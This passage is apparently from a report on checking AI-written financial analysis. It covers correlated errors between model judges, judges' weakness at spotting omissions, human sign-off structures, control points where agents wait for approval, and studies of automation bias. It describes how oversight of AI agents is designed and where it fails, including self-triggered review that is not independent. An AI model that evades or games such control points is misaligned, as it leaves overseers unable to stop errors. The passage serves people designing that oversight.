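The results in finance have been mixed. *FinVerify*, which combines a model with fixed rules, was tested against a language model judge on 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong. The judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers, while *FinVerify* accepted 21. But *FinVerify* also accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers. It rejected or abstained on 267 answers in total, so a person would have had to look at about three-quarters of them all. The comparison also favours *FinVerify*, because it could read filing tables that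 the judge did not have and its developers designed its rules around errors in the same answers.

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The information a reviewing model receives matters as much as its ability. In the Boeing example from Singh and Pawar, the reviewing agent approved a false cost figure because it had no filings to compare it with. For the packaging memo, the second model could be given the loan agreement and asked to list everything that counts as debt, without seeing the first model's ratio. Code can then compare the list with the items in the calculation. This would be a better check than asking the second model, "Is this memo correct?"

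### Why two models miss the same error

Different companies train their models on much of the same text. If most of that text leaves leases out of net debt, two companies' models may both leave them out.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem as a formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. The chance that both accept it is

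*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. The second model then accepts 37% of the false claims that the first accepted, compared with 10% when their errors are unrelated.

Choosing a critic from a different family of models may only slightly reduce the chance that both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models on general true-or-false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one type of classifier, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The accuracy of each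 model also affects the result, so a bank should not choose a weaker critic just because it comes from another developer.

Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong on one set of tests. It also found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so a second model may be less help in catching the mistakes they still make.

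A bank can catch some shared errors by asking each model about opposite claims, such as "the ratio is above the limit" and "the ratio is not above the limit". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But this check will miss the error if both models leave the leases out of the calculation, because each will consistently reject the first claim and accept the second even though the company is in breach.

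### Why omissions are harder to find

Checking each statement in a memo won't reveal what the memo omits. To find an omission, the checker has to read the sources, decide what the memo should have included and see whether it's there. Suppose one customer buys 40% of the packaging company's output under a contract that ends next year. Every figure and citation in the memo can be correct even if it never mentions this customer.

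Language models can be much worse at spotting omissions than at spotting added or altered content. Outside finance, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check AI-written clinical notes. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best design for spotting omissions included asking about completeness as well as accuracy, but still scored only 0.63.

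*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to correct 240 lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers added to the lists, but found only 10% to 15% of the valid answers removed from them. The largest model found more of the missing answers only by suggesting many unsupported ones. The gap may be smaller when models have extra information to help them, which these did not.

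A bank can make some omissions easier to find by giving the tool a list of required items, such as the largest customers, debts due within a year and pending lawsuits, and having it report each one or write "not disclosed". Software can then search the sources for any item marked "not disclosed". In the memos that Luo and colleagues studied, Codex wrongly wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. The checking software caught these errors because each was a definite claim about the documents.

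The list covers only what the bank anticipated. It may include lawsuits and customers but not a factory lease that ends before the loan does. To find that, someone who understands the business has to read the documents and decide what matters before seeing the memo.

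## Organising human review and sign-off

After automated checks, people still have to judge matters such as whether a conclusion follows and whether something important is missing. The FRC's non-binding guidance distinguishes reviewing a tool's final output from overseeing an agent as it works. According to the FRC, a review reduces risk only if suitable people carry it out and take suitable steps.

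### Who should review

The FRC says reviewers need the competence to spot possible faults in the output. Audit and accounting expertise is enough for some uses, while others need a specialist. A simple test is whether the reviewer could have done the analysis without the tool, given enough time. Whoever reviews the packaging company's credit memo must know that loan agreements define debt in their own way, or they will see nothing odd in a debt ratio of 3.0.

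The reviewer also has to understand the tool. The FRC suggests training staff in the tool's purpose, its known weaknesses and ways to avoid automation bias. If the bank's tests showed that the tool often leaves out leases, the reviewer should check for missing leases first. The bank should also avoid relying on a reviewer who gains from a favourable answer, such as a loan officer whose bonus depends on the amount lent.

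### What the reviewer does

The reviewer needs the memo, the source documents, the passage code behind each figure, the instructions given to the tool and the results of the automated checks. The list of statements the software could not confirm is especially useful, because nobody has checked those yet. The FRC also suggests building tools that explain their outputs, for example by showing the chain of reasoning. An explanation can help the reviewer decide where to look, but the model generated it too, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

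The reviewer should start work before opening the memo. The FRC says that a review may involve forming an independent view of some or all of the output. An auditor might list a company's main risks and then compare that list with the tool's. The FRC doesn't require auditors to make their own list first, but doing so helps for the same reason as in a pilot. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026), a study of what large UK audit firms disclose about AI, warns that a tool's first draft can become "a powerful anchor" for the professional's own judgement. For the packaging company, the reviewer could spend half an hour with the accounts and the loan agreement and note the largest customers, the definition of debt, roughly how far the company is from the loan's limit, and the repayments due this year. Anything in these notes that is missing from the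 memo is a possible omission.

Next, the reviewer tests the memo against its sources, starting with the figures that support the recommendation. For each figure, the reviewer opens the cited passage and checks the definition, period and unit as well as the digits. The FRC also wants reviewers to evaluate whether the output is internally consistent and fits what they know about the company. These checks can be quick. Ghani, an accounting manager at Ooredoo Qatar who wrote about AI errors in ACCA's magazine in August 2026, describes a report that EY Canada recalled in May. A reviewer could have found a contradiction in it without opening any sources. The summary put the global market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, of which customers had left 30% to 50% unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

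Ghani thinks someone probably did review the withdrawn Big Four reports, but with methods designed to catch human mistakes such as a wrong calculation. He proposes a minimum list for reviewing AI-written reports: approved tools, standard prompts, labels on AI-written text, performance and confidence measures, manual verification of inputs and sources, and an analytical review of the figures. The last two matter most, because a memo can come from an approved tool and a standard prompt, carry all the right labels and still be wrong about the debt.

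Reviewers should refer some findings to someone else. A reviewer who doesn't understand how the agreement treats leases should ask a specialist. If a finding could change the recommendation, as a breached loan limit could, the reviewer should tell whoever approves the loan. If it looks like an error the tool makes repeatedly, the reviewer should also tell the tool's owner, because other memos may contain it. The bank should write down when to refer a finding, because otherwise a reviewer with a deadline may correct the one figure without telling anyone.

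Finally, the reviewer signs a statement of what they did and did not check. A signature alone or a general statement is hard to interpret afterwards. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework for bank examiners, and a footnote describes the content as "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human" but does not identify the person or the checks. A credit committee deciding on a loan needs something more like this: "I read the accounts and the loan agreement before the memo. I traced the 14 figures listed below to their sources and recalculated the debt ratio. I did not check the market forecast." The last sentence is probably the most useful because it shows the next reviewer where to start.

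### Levels of sign-off

Several people usually look at important work before it leaves a firm. They add most when they do different things.

| | Preparer's check | Manager's review | Independent quality review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The person who ran the tool | A senior person who knows the client and the subject | A person outside the team with no stake in the result |
| **Question** | Does each statement match its source? | Is the analysis right, complete and fit for the decision? | Were the main judgements sound, and did the team really review the work? |
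| **Main work** | Traces figures, resolves failed checks and deletes unsupported claims | Forms an independent view, tests the key figures and challenges the conclusions | Re-examines the few most important judgements and the evidence for them |
| **What the signature asserts** | "I checked these statements against these sources." | "I agree with the conclusion, for these reasons." | "I challenged the main judgements and have no unresolved concerns." |

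The preparer has to check the analysis first, because a manager who spends an hour correcting units has less time to ask whether the company can repay the loan. The manager should then retrace a few of the figures to see whether the preparer checked them properly, rather than repeat the whole check.

In UK audits, part of this structure is compulsory. ISQM (UK) 1 requires an independent quality review for audits of listed companies, and ISQM (UK) 2 bars members of the audit team from performing it. The reviewer does not take over the engagement partner's job. In *The risks and rewards of AI*, the law firm RPC reads the FRC's guidance as leaving full responsibility for audit quality with the firm and the engagement partner.

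A firm can also add a review earlier, while there is still time to change the work. PwC's *Transparency Report 2025* describes "Real Time Reviews", in which specialists from its UK firm give high-risk areas an additional review during the audit. These reviews are not specific to AI, but their timing would suit AI-generated analysis well, since a team that finds a misread contract in the second week can still redo the tests that depend on it.

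### A review budget

Nobody has time to check everything at every level, so a firm has to decide where its reviewers' hours will do most good. Suppose a bank's tool writes a batch of credit memos containing 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer needs three minutes for each statement and catches 70% of the errors examined. All these numbers are invented. If *E* is the number of errors, *c* the share of them in the part that the reviewer examines, and *d* the share of examined errors that the reviewer catches, then

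errors left = *E*(1 − *cd*)

A full review has *c* = 1 and leaves 20 × (1 − 0.7) = 6 errors. A random quarter contains a quarter of the errors on average, so reviewing it leaves 20 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.7) = 16.5. If the bank can pick out a quarter that holds 80% of the errors, reviewing it takes the same number of hours and leaves 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 8.8.

| Review | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
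|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 12.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Targeted quarter | 12.5 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Targeted quarter, two reviewers | 25 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| Full review | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| Full review, two reviewers | 100 | 18.2 | 1.8 |

The rows with two reviewers assume that the reviewers miss errors independently, so the second catches 70% of the errors the first missed. On that assumption, two people who each read the targeted quarter do slightly better than one person who reads everything, in half the total reviewing time.

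The assumption that two reviewers miss errors independently is doubtful, because colleagues often share training and blind spots. The formula for two models' shared errors also applies to two reviewers. If each misses 30% of the errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 15.3%, and two full reviews leave about 3.1 errors instead of 1.8. If neither reviewer knows that the loan agreement counts leases, both will miss every error of that kind. A bank that pays for a second review should therefore give it to someone with different knowledge and withhold the first reviewer's conclusions until the end.

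The targeted review depends just as heavily on the chosen quarter containing 80% of the errors. If it contained only 40%, the review would leave 14.4 errors, not much better than reviewing a random quarter. Good candidates for targeted review are statements that the software could not confirm, figures that depend on a contract's definition, and claims essential to the recommendation. The bank can test its choice by also checking a random sample of the other 750 statements. About one in 190 of them will be wrong if the targeted quarter contains 80% of the errors, and about one in 60 if it contains only 40%. A sample of 50 from one batch would rarely reveal the difference, so the bank should combine the results from many batches.

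This arithmetic covers only errors in statements that the tool wrote, so the reviewer has to look for omissions separately. It also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that people are used to trusting humans but not all humans are trustworthy. If the reviewer wrongly changes one in 200 of the 980 correct statements, a full review adds about five errors and leaves 11 in total. The bank can reduce this number by requiring a source for every correction, as it does for every claim.

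### Where an agent should stop

An agent can send an email or post a payment before it produces a final output to review, so its designers have to decide in advance where it must wait for a person. According to the FRC, these control points might come when an intermediate result is ready, before certain actions, or after a set amount of time or activity. At each one, the person may review the result, let the agent continue or choose what it does next.

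For an agent that drafts credit memos, one good place for a control point is between extracting the figures and calculating with them. A reviewer can compare 30 figures with the accounts fairly quickly. Errors are harder to see once the figures have been turned into ratios and sentences, as the planted errors in the pipeline of agents showed. Stopping early also saves work, since a late discovery may mean repeating the whole workflow, as the FRC points out. Another control point belongs before any step that the bank cannot undo or that outsiders will see, such as writing to the borrower. A time limit is useful too, since an agent still searching after an hour may have misunderstood the task.

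The bank then has to decide whether people will approve steps or monitor them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's non-binding framework, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before the system carries it out. The alternative is "human-on-the-loop" monitoring. The choice may depend on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse the action, and the volume of work.

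The volume of entries often determines whether a person can approve each one. If a person needs two minutes to approve each of the ledger agent's 4,000 monthly entries, approval takes 133 hours a month, which is close to a full-time job. If they approve only the 80 entries above £10,000, it takes less than three hours. For tools that match transactions, Ghani similarly suggests that a person resolve unmatched transactions before they go any further, and that someone check the high-confidence matches for errors afterwards.

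Monitoring can easily happen too late to stop the agent. If the agent posts 500 entries overnight and an accountant reads the log at nine in the morning, the accountant has the authority to intervene, but the entries have already been posted. The firm could keep the entries in a queue until somebody has looked at them, or make the agent halt after 50 entries or after the first one that breaks a rule.

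Approving each step will become less practical as agents do more. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables in February wanted to shift towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The case for this shift is reasonable for routine steps but much weaker for rare and irreversible ones, where an approval takes a few minutes and later monitoring cannot undo a mistake.

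An approver also needs enough information to know when to refuse. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers in its technical documentation to show the approver the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. It also recommends a time limit and an escalation path so that the agent does not wait indefinitely if the approver is away. The safe default when the time runs out is to pass the request to someone else or cancel the action, because letting the agent proceed without an answer would bypass the control point. The FRC treats the approver's decisions at control points as inputs to the tool, which can make its output deficient if the approver does not understand the task or shows automation bias.

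Who or what triggers the stop is just as important. Many designs, including the FRC's contract tool, have the model request human review when its confidence is low, which misses errors it makes with high confidence. Shankar S, an individual responding to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, objects more generally that such oversight is not independent of the system it oversees. Triggers based on the amount, the type of account, a new supplier or random selection do not have this weakness. A firm can keep the model's own requests as well.

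### What firms say they require

The large audit firms all say that people remain in charge of AI-assisted work. The account below draws mostly on the firms' own statements, which describe their policies but don't show how well staff follow them.

PwC says in its *Transparency Report 2025* that accounting experts put likely questions to ChatAssurance, its accounting and reporting chatbot, before releasing it, and that staff received guidance on checking its answers against the sources it links to. Deloitte (2026) says that the agents in its audit platform extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and develop preliminary conclusions "for professionals to review". In a Center for Audit Quality publication, Deloitte also says that it trains staff in the limits of AI and that technology does not replace professional judgement. EY (2026) says it has built a training programme for all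 its audit and technology risk staff worldwide and tested its new tools in line with nine principles of responsible AI. Outside auditing, a Goldman Sachs executive told Axios in 2025 that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work.

KPMG's technology chief for audit told International Accounting Bulletin that its auditors learn to use AI with "a human-in-the-loop mindset". In June 2026, the detection company GPTZero found inaccurate case studies in a KPMG report about agentic AI, and KPMG withdrew it. KPMG responded that it expects all staff to follow its guidelines, including human oversight to validate content and verify sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The report was not an audit, and audits go through more review than marketing does, but the case shows that a firm can require human oversight and still publish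 errors.

KPMG has since gone much further, completing its first AI-driven audit of a large listed company in a trial alongside a conventional audit, as Umesh (2026) reported in November in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*. According to Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, the firm considers the agents nearly as good as its staff, and its head of audit says that people remain essential. Running both audits gives reviewers a complete independent view to compare with the agents' work, but is far too expensive to do for every client. The trial therefore cannot show how much review the agents would need without a parallel audit.

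*Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* compared what the UK firms of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC disclosed in their 2024 transparency reports. It scored each firm on seven subjects, including human oversight, testing and training, with totals from 71.4 to 100 out of 100. All four firms kept responsibility with human professionals. They were least consistent about validating AI and about explaining how an AI output had affected a judgement. One person did all the scoring, and a firm could score 100 for the reviews it described even if its staff seldom carried them out. More useful figures would be the hours reviewers spend, the share of outputs they correct and the errors later checks find.

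### How reviews go wrong

The simplest failure is approval without reading. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes reviewers who see only a narrow part of what a system has done, or who may disagree but lack the time to do so properly, until review becomes "a quick click". A firm can look for this in its own records. Suppose tests find an error in one memo in ten, and a careful reviewer catches 70% of them. That reviewer would correct about 7% of memos, so the chance of approving 40 in a row without a correction is only about 5%. A run that long is a good reason to check the reviewer's notes, as is the approval of a long memo ninety seconds after it was opened.

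Sometimes the tool produces more than even a willing reviewer can check. Suppose the bank allows 25 hours to review all 1,000 statements, half the time needed, and hurrying cuts the catch rate from 70% to 40%. The review would leave 12 errors. Spending 12.5 hours on a careful review of the targeted quarter would leave 8.8. The bank would do better to admit that it reviews only part of the output, or to have the tool write fewer memos, than to claim a full review that nobody has time to do.

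Firms may also give the review to juniors, who are cheaper and used to do the drafting. A trainee who has never built a cash flow forecast can confirm that its figures match the accounts but will struggle to see that its assumptions are unrealistic. This problem may grow over time. *AI in accountancy*, Herman's preview of research by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, lists weaker training for junior staff among the pitfalls of generative AI. The FRC also mentions the risk that firms will lose human expertise, though it leaves the subject outside its guidance. A firm can have trainees trace figures and leave judgements to experienced staff, but it then needs another way to train future reviewers. One option is to have trainees prepare some analyses by hand before comparing them with the tool's, which takes time but prepares them to review later.

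Fluent writing makes AI drafts harder to review. People often write clumsily when they are unsure, and experienced managers learn to look more closely at those passages. A language model can write about an invented forecast as smoothly as about audited revenue. Its headings can also mislead, because a reviewer may not think about customers if the memo has no heading for them. The ICAS research also warns against relying too much on AI-generated structures. One remedy is to show the reviewer a table before the prose, with one row per claim giving its source and the result of the automated check. A forecast with no source is much easier to notice in the table than in a well-written paragraph.

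## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The review budget uses an invented figure of 70% for the share of errors that reviewers catch. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this is about right for simple slips but too high for errors of meaning.

### Checking figures and budgets

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the US check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers judged whether each figure, given "according to the AI", was correct. But the researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could plant the kinds of error they had seen language models make. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

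Participants judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | A similar error in the packaging company's memo | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | EBITDA of £62.1m instead of £61.2m | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | Last year's EBITDA | About 77% |
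| Figure that breaks the stated definition | Net debt without the leases | 31% |

A bank needs human reviewers mainly to catch errors of definition, which the participants usually missed. A credit officer would presumably do better than 31%, because the participants had only a short tutorial and an on-screen list of rules.

Participants also rejected fewer figures, whether correct or incorrect, when they had to type in the right figure after rejecting one. Many review screens similarly require one click to approve but a written reason to reject. A firm could ask for a short note in both cases.

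Finance managers have also done poorly at a task closer to their own work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers scored them with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are real errors) and recall *R* (the share of real errors that the reviewer flags):

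*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Managers who believed they had used an AI tool to write the drafts scored 0.48 on average. That score would mean they caught only 32% of the errors if every item they flagged was a real error, or 46% if half of their flags were false alarms. Other managers, who were told that a junior employee had written the same documents, scored almost exactly the same. People are not very good at finding errors in budgets, whoever wrote them, and a firm that replaces a junior employee's draft with an AI draft should not expect the review to get better.

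Reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error when the work involves judgement. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 data analyses by AI agents. Three reviewers judged each analysis from a structured summary of its method. Their agreement on whether an analysis had a major error was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree in the same way about a growth forecast in a credit memo, so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that another would approve.

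### When reviewers defer to the tool

Low catch rates alone don't prove automation bias, because a reviewer can miss an error without trusting the AI. To isolate the bias, researchers have to show people the same error and change only what they are told about its source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek schoolteachers corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The work deserved either 8 or 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and half that an AI system had. When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and 22% further from it if the proposal supposedly came from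 the AI. When the proposed mark was too high, the stated source made no significant difference.

The task was about as easy as checking can be, since the teachers only had to count the right answers. An error of 1.4 points remained when the proposed answer carried a colleague's name, and the AI label added only about 0.3 points, so most of the problem was deference to any proposed answer. The extra deference to AI appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, and firms tend to pick similar people to lead their AI projects. However, the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

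In the best-known earlier study, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a set of business tasks, with or without GPT-4. On most tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers. On one problem designed to make the model go wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than the consultants without it. A current model would probably solve that problem, but people can still be misled when a model's wrong answer looks finished.

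Later work suggests that automation bias is less of a danger for experts doing their own jobs. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where other studies of this kind did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

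### When reviewers distrust the tool

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of giving a machine's evidence too little weight, known as algorithm aversion. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested this on the allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. In the experiment, 170 audit seniors received the same evidence from their own firm that a client's allowance was too low. Some read that the firm's human valuation specialists had produced the evidence, and others read that its AI system had.

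When the client had used a structured method based on market data, auditors with the AI evidence proposed an adjustment 43% smaller than those with the human evidence. When the client's method relied more on its own staff's judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. This contrast is fragile because it loses statistical significance if the results include 29 people who misidentified a basic fact of the case. The published version reports the same pattern.

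In this experiment, distrust of the AI made auditors less sceptical of the client, because they discounted the AI's evidence against management's number and ended up closer to that number. Such distrust is easy to mistake for professional scepticism.

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer a reason for the distrust. They asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, and then to assess a client's aggressive discount rate with advice from a specialist. The specialist always criticised the rate, but relied more heavily on AI in some cases than in others. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which were often digital ones, gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI and accepted the client's rate more readily, while those who had written about their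 strengths did not. The article does not report the size of these effects. Moone (2026), in *Study*, adds that the participants came from several major audit firms in the Netherlands and worked on paper under supervision, which makes careless answers less likely.

Over-reliance and distrust can occur in the same firm, and perhaps in the same person. The teachers had only their own count to compare with the AI's mark, while the auditors had a client's figure and the plausible method behind it. A reviewer may well accept an AI-written memo when nobody disputes it, then discount an AI warning when a confident finance director disputes it. A firm that only warns its staff against trusting AI could make them more likely to wrongly discount AI warnings.

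### Accountants and loan officers at work

Field studies observe working professionals but seldom have a clean comparison. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and examined hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and sorted transactions into 12% more accounts.

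Choi and Xie treat the last two results as better reporting quality. The results do show that the books were completed faster and in more detail, but a transaction can be recorded in a very specific account and still be in the wrong one. Accountants also chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have been more productive even without it. A small pilot experiment avoided that problem by assigning the tool at random. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the paper as saying that participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

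The findings on experience are more useful for organising a review. More experienced accountants used AI more for simple tasks such as categorising transactions, and less for complex ones such as accruals (income and costs recorded before any cash moves). The software showed a confidence score. According to Stanford GSB, Choi's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept output even when it was flagged as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, say that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. Giving the review to juniors therefore risks both kinds of error.

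The best evidence that people can improve on an AI's answer comes from a study of loan officers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that a lender in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate, and a loan officer decided. The officers' terms earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the lender would have earned on the AI's terms, according to the study's estimate. The officers' terms were more profitable on 57% of the loans.

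The officers did best when they had information that the model lacked. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they lagged behind colleagues on a screen showing everyone's approvals, and during the busiest hours of the day. The busy-hours effect was about 0.23% of the loan, roughly as large as the officers' average gain of 0.21%, so a tired reviewer may add no value.

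The officers lent 27% more per loan than the AI recommended, so part of the extra profit may come from larger loans rather than better judgement. The profit from the AI's recommendations is an estimate that assumes the risk of default would be the same on different terms, and the data exclude loans the officers refused. The model was a conventional scoring system with about 20,000 variables, not one that writes memos.

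### How far the experiments apply

Online workers lack an accountant's knowledge, so the catch rates Beck and colleagues found are probably lower than professionals would achieve. Participants in these experiments also know they are in a study and have no other work waiting, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in ordinary work. Results from teachers marking exercises and managers reading job descriptions are only a rough guide to credit review.

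Beck, Wiles and Goulas and their colleagues wrote or planted the errors themselves, so a newer model would not have changed what the participants saw. But today's best models still make errors that are different and often subtler, and a reviewer who catches a planted typing error may miss them. The auditors in *Man Versus Machine* made their choices before ChatGPT existed and might now be more used to evidence from AI.

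The error rates are the most artificial feature of these experiments. In the scored part of the emissions experiment, 57% of the figures were wrong, whereas official documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims in the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked.

### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many empty images, searchers learn to give up sooner.

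Document review has a similar problem, and the economics make it worse. Suppose a close reading of a memo costs *c* in time, the memo has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, the reader catches such errors with probability *d*, and a missed error costs *L*. The reading is worth doing if

*pdL* > *c*

If a careful reading costs £100 and catches 70% of serious errors, and each missed error costs £20,000, the reading pays for itself when more than about 0.7% of memos contain a serious error. As a tool improves, the true error rate falls towards that threshold, and reviewers may believe it is below the threshold before it is. Reviewers also put in all the time a careful reading takes but usually bear only a small part of the loss from a missed error, so they have a reason to stop reading carefully well before the bank would want them to.

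If one memo in 200 contains a serious error, there is a 61% chance that the next 100 memos contain none, so a reviewer who skims all of them will probably conclude that skimming is safe. The Breakthrough Journal essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that this lapse in checking is a greater danger than the errors themselves.

A more accurate tool can fail to reduce the number of faulty memos a bank releases if reviewers check its work less carefully. If a tool makes errors in 10% of memos and a reviewer catches 70% of them, 3 in 100 memos go out with errors. If a new version halves the error rate to 5% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40%, the bank still releases 3 faulty memos in 100. In an earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters assessed job applications less accurately with a better AI than with a poorer one, because they put in less effort.

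Beck and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find it. Participants who first saw three correct figures were no less accurate afterwards than those who first saw three wrong ones. However, three figures are far fewer than an office reviewer sees in months of good output.

### Testing the remedies

The nearest field evidence on whether reviewers should form a view before seeing the AI's answer comes from a loan experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Critical evaluation is not quite the same as writing down an answer before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality,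 or can strengthen a user's attachment to a mistaken first view. For example, a reviewer who forgets to include the leases and calculates a debt ratio of 3.0 will be reassured when the memo contains the same error.

**Displayed confidence.** In Choi and Xie's data, confidence scores helped the people who already knew how to use them. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) found that a high but imperfect published accuracy rate did less to increase reliance on an algorithm than on a human adviser, and that this difference was larger for financial reporting decisions than for operating decisions. People seem to forgive a person's occasional mistakes more readily than a machine's. A confidence score is safer if a low value triggers a fixed action, such as referral to a senior, so that a junior does not have to interpret it.

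**Explanations.** *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* reviews earlier research which found that explanations can change how much people rely on AI without improving the results they achieve together. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that less specific explanations led auditors to think less about the evidence and to make judgements typical of algorithm aversion. A reviewer can check an explanation such as "net debt excludes leases of £24.5m, note 17", but can only agree or disagree with "leverage is moderate given the company's profile".

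**Warnings and training.** Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with a medical task. In one, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. However, noticing some errors is easier than catching a particular one, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Training can even lower accuracy. In the 2023 consultants' experiment, people who had received a short introduction to using GPT-4 solved the difficult problem 60% of the time, compared with 70% for those who used it without the introduction. The introduction taught them to get more out of the tool, but reviewers need practice in finding its errors. For experienced auditors, it may help to present this practice as an extension of skills they already have.

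**Seeded errors.** A firm can plant known errors in some memos, as airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. This makes errors less rare and lets the firm measure how many its reviewers catch. The experiments above used planted errors only to measure detection, so they don't show that reviewers who expect such errors read more carefully. The measurement is also rough for individuals. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100 across a team, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The firm must remove every planted error before it releases a memo.

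**Personal accountability.** In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its loan officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Before the change, lending to someone from the officer's home town reduced the officer's contribution by about 1.6% of the loan. Afterwards the reduction was 0.3% and no longer statistically significant. The damage from busy hours rose from zero to 0.6%, and the damage from lagging behind colleagues also grew. Other things may have changed in the same months, but the pattern is plausible, because the threat of consequences can discourage favouritism but cannot make people less tired or give them knowledge they lack. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference.

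### Protection, or someone to blame

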